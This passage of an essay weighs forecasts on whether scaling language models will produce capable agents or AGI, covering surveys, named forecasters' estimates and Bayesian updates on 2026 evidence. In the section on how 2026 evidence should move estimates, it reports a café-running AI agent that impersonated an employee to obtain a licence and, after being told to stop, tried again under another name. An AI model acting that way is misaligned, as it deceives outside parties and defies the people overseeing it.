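Benson-Tilsen's own estimates are far lower. He thought it less than 4% likely that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030, though obviously more than 0.1%. Demski, replying in the comments, gave Benson-Tilsen's probability as 0.5 to 1%. Benson-Tilsen would have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but he wouldn't have found it so strange.

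Both men had an unusually demanding event in mind. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that affects the world as much as humanity does, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful technology. An agent that could hold an office job would fall well short of this.

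A probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 3 to 2, and 4% to odds of 1 to 24. To move from 60% to 4%, a person would need evidence 36 times as likely if the prediction is false as if it is true, and a single benchmark result is unlikely to be that strong.

Both estimates cover more than scaling. Demski counted on new training methods as well as larger training runs, so the outcome he gave a 60% chance could happen even if premise 5 is true.

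Demski expected the yearly chance to fall steeply after 2030, when spending on computing power can no longer grow so fast. A lack of dramatic results by then would also count somewhat against the whole approach. His 60% after five years therefore implies less than the 84% after ten years that a constant yearly chance would give. Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski's probability was so concentrated on needing only one or two more tenfold increases in computing power. He would have expected it to be spread over everything from a small change in the algorithms to a very large one.

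Demski acknowledged that his estimates were unstable. His median date for superintelligence tended to be decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talked with Daniel Kokotajlo. His 60% describes what he thought in the summer of 2025, shortly after the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had persuaded him.

Cole Wyeth's figure of 75% or more was conditional on competent agentic behaviour and had no date. At the time, he thought 60% by 2030 was too high. Agents still fail the more realistic version of his test, so it would be wrong to cite 75% as his unconditional estimate.

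### Surveys and forecasts

The most widely quoted survey on scaling accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, about two-thirds of them from universities.

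The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Two respondents who put the chance at 40% and 5% could both have called it unlikely. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. A chapter on a different theme, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports that only 36% of them answered its questions. If the same share answered the question about scaling, the 76% would be about 130 people. The researchers who cared most about general intelligence may also have been the most likely to answer.

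The question covered all current approaches, not only language models, so the answer is more pessimistic about language models than it first appears. But it was about AGI, which takes more than agency, so someone could expect scaling to produce competent agents and still answer "unlikely". The report's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the improvement in agents. It listed long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular events among the weaknesses of current systems, much as Noosphere89 did that summer.

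Greenblatt's estimate is closer to premise 5. In mid-2025 he gave about a 65% chance that language models would basically scale to AGI, or to full automation of AI research, and remain the key method. He counted reinforcement learning on agentic tasks as part of this approach. He said his view was not very well considered, but he couldn't imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

Greenblatt's 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035. If a person gave that a 50% chance, the probability that AGI arrives by then and that scaling is enough would be about 33%. The condition also favours scaling, because an early arrival leaves less time to invent and develop a replacement. Greenblatt's unconditional probability that scaling is enough should therefore be lower than 65%.

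He gave only about 30% to superintelligence made basically by scaling language models, and said he felt even more confused about this. The drop from 65% makes sense if language models doing automated research would probably find a better method, and be replaced by it, before they reached superintelligence.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Otherwise, he thought existing techniques would be enough "with some innovation", which may be more than scaling alone. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Noosphere89's 52%, which is about agency rather than AGI. Scaling that is enough for AGI is also enough for agency, but it could produce agency without reaching AGI. Someone who gives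 scaling a 50% chance of reaching AGI should therefore give it at least a 50% chance of producing agency.

Most other forecasts give a date for some achievement, regardless of the method used to reach it. The AI Futures Project publishes median dates for its Automated Coder milestone, which covers only software engineering. In its early 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

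Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a harder event, an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. He put the probability at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* Clark's 60% is more aggressive than Lifland's forecast, because his event seems to require everything an Automated Coder does and much more. He also works for a company that is trying to bring it about. AI Futures treats such statements as weak evidence, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies expected the milestone by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

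The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, was 2047. Together, the experts' two numbers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence. The definition is also demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Elsewhere the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

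A forecast for general AI can depend heavily on how the term is defined. In late July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. A journalist could honestly report either date as the site's forecast for general AI.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Estimate | What scaling covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
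| Noosphere89, July 2025 | Models don't scale to better agency | None | 52% | Not defined |
| AAAI, early 2025 | Scaling leads to AGI | None | 76% of respondents say unlikely or very unlikely | All current AI approaches |
| Greenblatt, mid-2025 | Language models scale to AGI or automated AI research | 2035, assuming AGI arrives before then | 65% | Includes reinforcement learning on agentic tasks |
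| Greenblatt, mid-2025 | Scaling language models produces superintelligence | None stated | About 30% | Language models |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI needs one or two more big ideas | None | About 50% | Existing techniques with some innovation |
| Demski, July 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 60% | Any method |
| Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | AGI from the companies' current work | 2030 | Under 4% | The companies' current work |
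| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median date | Mid-2028 | Any method |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median date | Mid-2030 | Any method |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | 2027 and end of 2028 | 30% and 60% | Any method |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, on a demanding definition | 2100 | 80%, with a median of 2050 if it arrives | Any method |
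| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI, and the first general AI system | Median dates | August 2028 and October 2032 | Any method |

Only the first five rows address whether scaling is enough, and only Noosphere89's is about agency in particular. Benson-Tilsen's comes close, but a low chance by 2030 could also mean that scaling works slowly. The remaining rows give dates, and a late date could reflect a strict definition or an expectation that governments will slow development just as easily as doubts about scaling.

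### Why some researchers expect scaling to fall short

*A Bear Case*, published by Thane Ruthenis in March 2025, is the most detailed sceptical forecast. He expected none of the known ways of improving language models to reach AGI. He pictured a model's competence as separate points, each surrounded by a small area of similar problems whose solutions were in its training data. In his view, more training adds points without connecting them, so a model can do one task and fail another that any person who could do the first would find easy.

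According to this account, agency suffers especially. A model starts a task with memorised templates, but as the work proceeds, the situation becomes harder to describe with them, and the agent eventually loses track of it. Having more templates delays this but doesn't prevent it. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that work reliably in particular environments but fail outside them, and to bring little improvement where success is hard to check.

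He also pointed to the effort people had put into harnesses. He thought that if models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the crude harnesses of early 2023 would have brought it out. But today's agents use similar harnesses, which work far better with newer models, so the early failure is weak evidence of what training can add later.

His forecast has had a mixed record. He expected other views to lose most of their credibility by the end of 2025, but that was when many programmers started to trust agents with whole projects. Ports of large programs, such as Bun's, also count against his claim that agents break down once a codebase becomes complex. He was right that progress would be fastest where results are easy to check, and agents still do poorly at open-ended business. His one explicit exception was mathematics. If AI solved it, he wrote, he wouldn't know what followed, and the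 rest of his predictions might be invalid. The mathematical results of 2026 fall short of that, but they are closer to it than he expected.

Even Ruthenis did not rule out scaling. A comment below the essay, apparently his, puts a 20% chance on people building something out of language models that takes off. He guessed that AGI would otherwise come from a different approach in 5 to 15 years, because he thought few major insights were missing. He expected that AGI to be fatal for humanity by default, so he took little comfort in his doubts about language models.

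Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks scaling language models alone will not reach human-level AI. He would replace text prediction with a system that compresses what it sees into an abstract description, discards unimportant detail, and predicts how that description will change. A second system would act, observe the consequences and apply what it learned to new situations. With a good enough model of cause and effect, an agent could test a plan internally before carrying it out and break a vague goal, such as entering a new market, into smaller steps.

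Transformer describes two experiments that give conflicting evidence on whether language models acquire such a world model anyway. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found the state of the board represented in its internal activity. A later study trained models on driving directions for New York City. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity contained nonsensical routes. The second result is a reason to be cautious about judging agents by short tests, because a model can predict the usual next step well and still have an inaccurate world model.

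LeCun's alternative is at an early stage. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before. But the head of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. World models will also need much more data, preferably first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much harder to collect than text. So LeCun may be right about what language models lack and still be overtaken by companies that keep scaling them.

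Ilya Sutskever makes a more limited claim. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research, with much bigger computers. This is a judgement about where the next large gains will come from. He doesn't claim that scaling has stopped working, so a laboratory could agree with him and keep enlarging its models. OpenAI has done something like this by hiring Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer design that language models use, to study new architectures.

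These three are all convinced that human minds learn in some way that current training doesn't reproduce, but none has identified a measurement that shows scaling is about to stop. The best support for their view is how little experience people need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and still makes odd mistakes. But the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and inefficient learning matters less to a company that can generate enormous amounts of practice.

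### Whether a missing idea means a long wait

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if, as sceptics believe, it needs a new method. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an advance of similar size in about nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests another sixteen years until an advance as big as that.

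These are medians, and the chance of a much shorter wait is substantial. One formula that reproduces Alexander's numbers gives the chance of a new advance within x years as

x / (x + t),

where t is the number of years since the last one. At a t of 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years. At a t of 16, it reaches 25% after a little over five. So even someone convinced that language models are a dead end should give a replacement a one in four chance of appearing within three to five years, which is about as soon as many believers in scaling expect AGI.

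The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait for another advance like the transformer will exceed 27 years. Alexander has shown that needing a new method doesn't guarantee a long delay, but his rule is equally compatible with a long delay and a short one. The result also depends on which advances are counted. His list of landmarks includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer neural networks of 1967 and modern deep learning. It also includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and by his rule another advance of that size would be due in about two years.

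Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait. The field has far more researchers than it used to, and AI systems will increasingly help them, though the easy discoveries may be gone. Development should also be quicker, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent building up to the necessary scale, and the data centres now exist.

His second argument is that laboratories have little reason to risk trying a new method while the old one still improves with more computing power. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume. This assumes that one of those proposals works, which Benson-Tilsen would deny because he thinks the missing ideas are extremely rare. Greenblatt is also cautious about sudden breakthroughs. He gave about a 10% chance that a jump worth at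 least two years of normal progress would happen before AI fully automates AI research.

Alexander's argument changes the forecast for superintelligence more than the forecast for language models. If people invent a different kind of AI that removes the bottlenecks, B is still false. To estimate the chance of superintelligence by either route, we can add to P(B) the chance that language models fail and something else succeeds. If P(B) is the illustrative 44% and other methods have a 25% chance over the same period, the total is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.25, or 58%. Noosphere89, for example, expected superintelligence in the 2030s even if language models stalled.

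The formula also helps in reading forecasts that give only a date. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about two years away when he published it, and the formula gives an 18% chance of another advance like the transformer in that time. His forecast must therefore rely mostly on existing methods or small changes to them. A median of 2050 wouldn't support the same inference, because it leaves time for several new methods.

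### How the evidence of 2026 should move an estimate

To update a probability with Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds before the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Noosphere89's odds in favour of scaling were 48 to 52.

Since then METR's 50% horizon has grown roughly eightfold, apparently without any new way of learning. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours makes the same point about the agents that won over programmers in December 2025. As far as he could tell, they had improved through more scaling and reinforcement learning, without progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning or world models. Suppose this growth was three times as likely if scaling yields agency as if it doesn't. The odds then become 144 to 52, and P(S) rises from 48% to 73%.

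Results on messier work, by contrast, are evidence that scaling does not yield agency. Andon Labs has put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent, and its agent did almost no long-term planning. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence than the agents' behaviour. If results like these are twice as likely when scaling does not yield agency, P(S) falls back to 58%.

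With the earlier conditionals, P(B) rises from 44% to about 51%. The ratios of three and two are guesses, and someone who defines agency by METR's tasks will give the café less weight than someone who defines it by running a business. But it is hard to find a reasonable pair of ratios that doesn't raise a mid-2025 estimate, because the café and the shop would have to count for at least as much as an eightfold increase in the length of task that agents can complete.

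It is easy to count the same evidence more than once, because longer horizons, AI companies' fast-growing revenue and Anthropic's reports of faster research all partly reflect better coding agents. Multiplying the odds by three for each would raise P(S) to 96%, far more than one improvement in one field can justify.

Wiblin is one of several forecasters who have published revisions. In January 2026 he said he would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, and that 2029 or 2030 began to feel plausible. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. His timelines had shortened by about a year, which he thought typical of people who follow the subject closely. METR's trend had continued as he expected, so it did not change his view. He was surprised by how early agents became useful, how fast revenue grew, and how cheap it remained to let models reason for longer. He still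 saw a very real chance that the process would take until the mid-2030s.

AI Futures has explained its revisions in enough detail for readers to check which assumptions mattered. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

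If a year of work is 2,000 hours and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, an agent needs nearly 11 more doublings to reach a one-year horizon. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take until roughly the autumn of 2029. The old doubling time of 5.5 months would add about 16 months, while the old requirement of a three-year horizon would add only about 6, so the faster doubling time changes the date more than the lower requirement does. The autumn of 2029 is still more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast also depends on growth speeding up.

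Other people have changed their minds without giving a new probability. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. He could change his mind about how useful agents are without expecting AGI any sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and that there were no longer good quantitative signs that transformative AI is not coming soon. "Consistent with" is weaker than "likely", and he didn't say how probable he thought such timelines were.

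Some of Wiblin's remaining reasons for doubt lower P(S). Models may still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and practice on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks. His other reasons lower P(B|S), the chance of automation given agency. Self-improvement may require a wider range of skills than anyone has established, and computing power may limit experiments. A person could therefore become nearly certain that scaling yields agency and still doubt that language models will automate the research. If P(S) is 90% and P(B|S) falls from 80% to 40%, for example, P(B) is only 37%.

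In the discussion of Greenblatt's 65%, one commenter argued that if language models have not come close to automating AI research by 2030 to 2032, people should become much more confident that automating it requires a new method rather than more scaling. By then, further growth in computing power will depend on building new chip factories, and the supply of easily available text will have run out.
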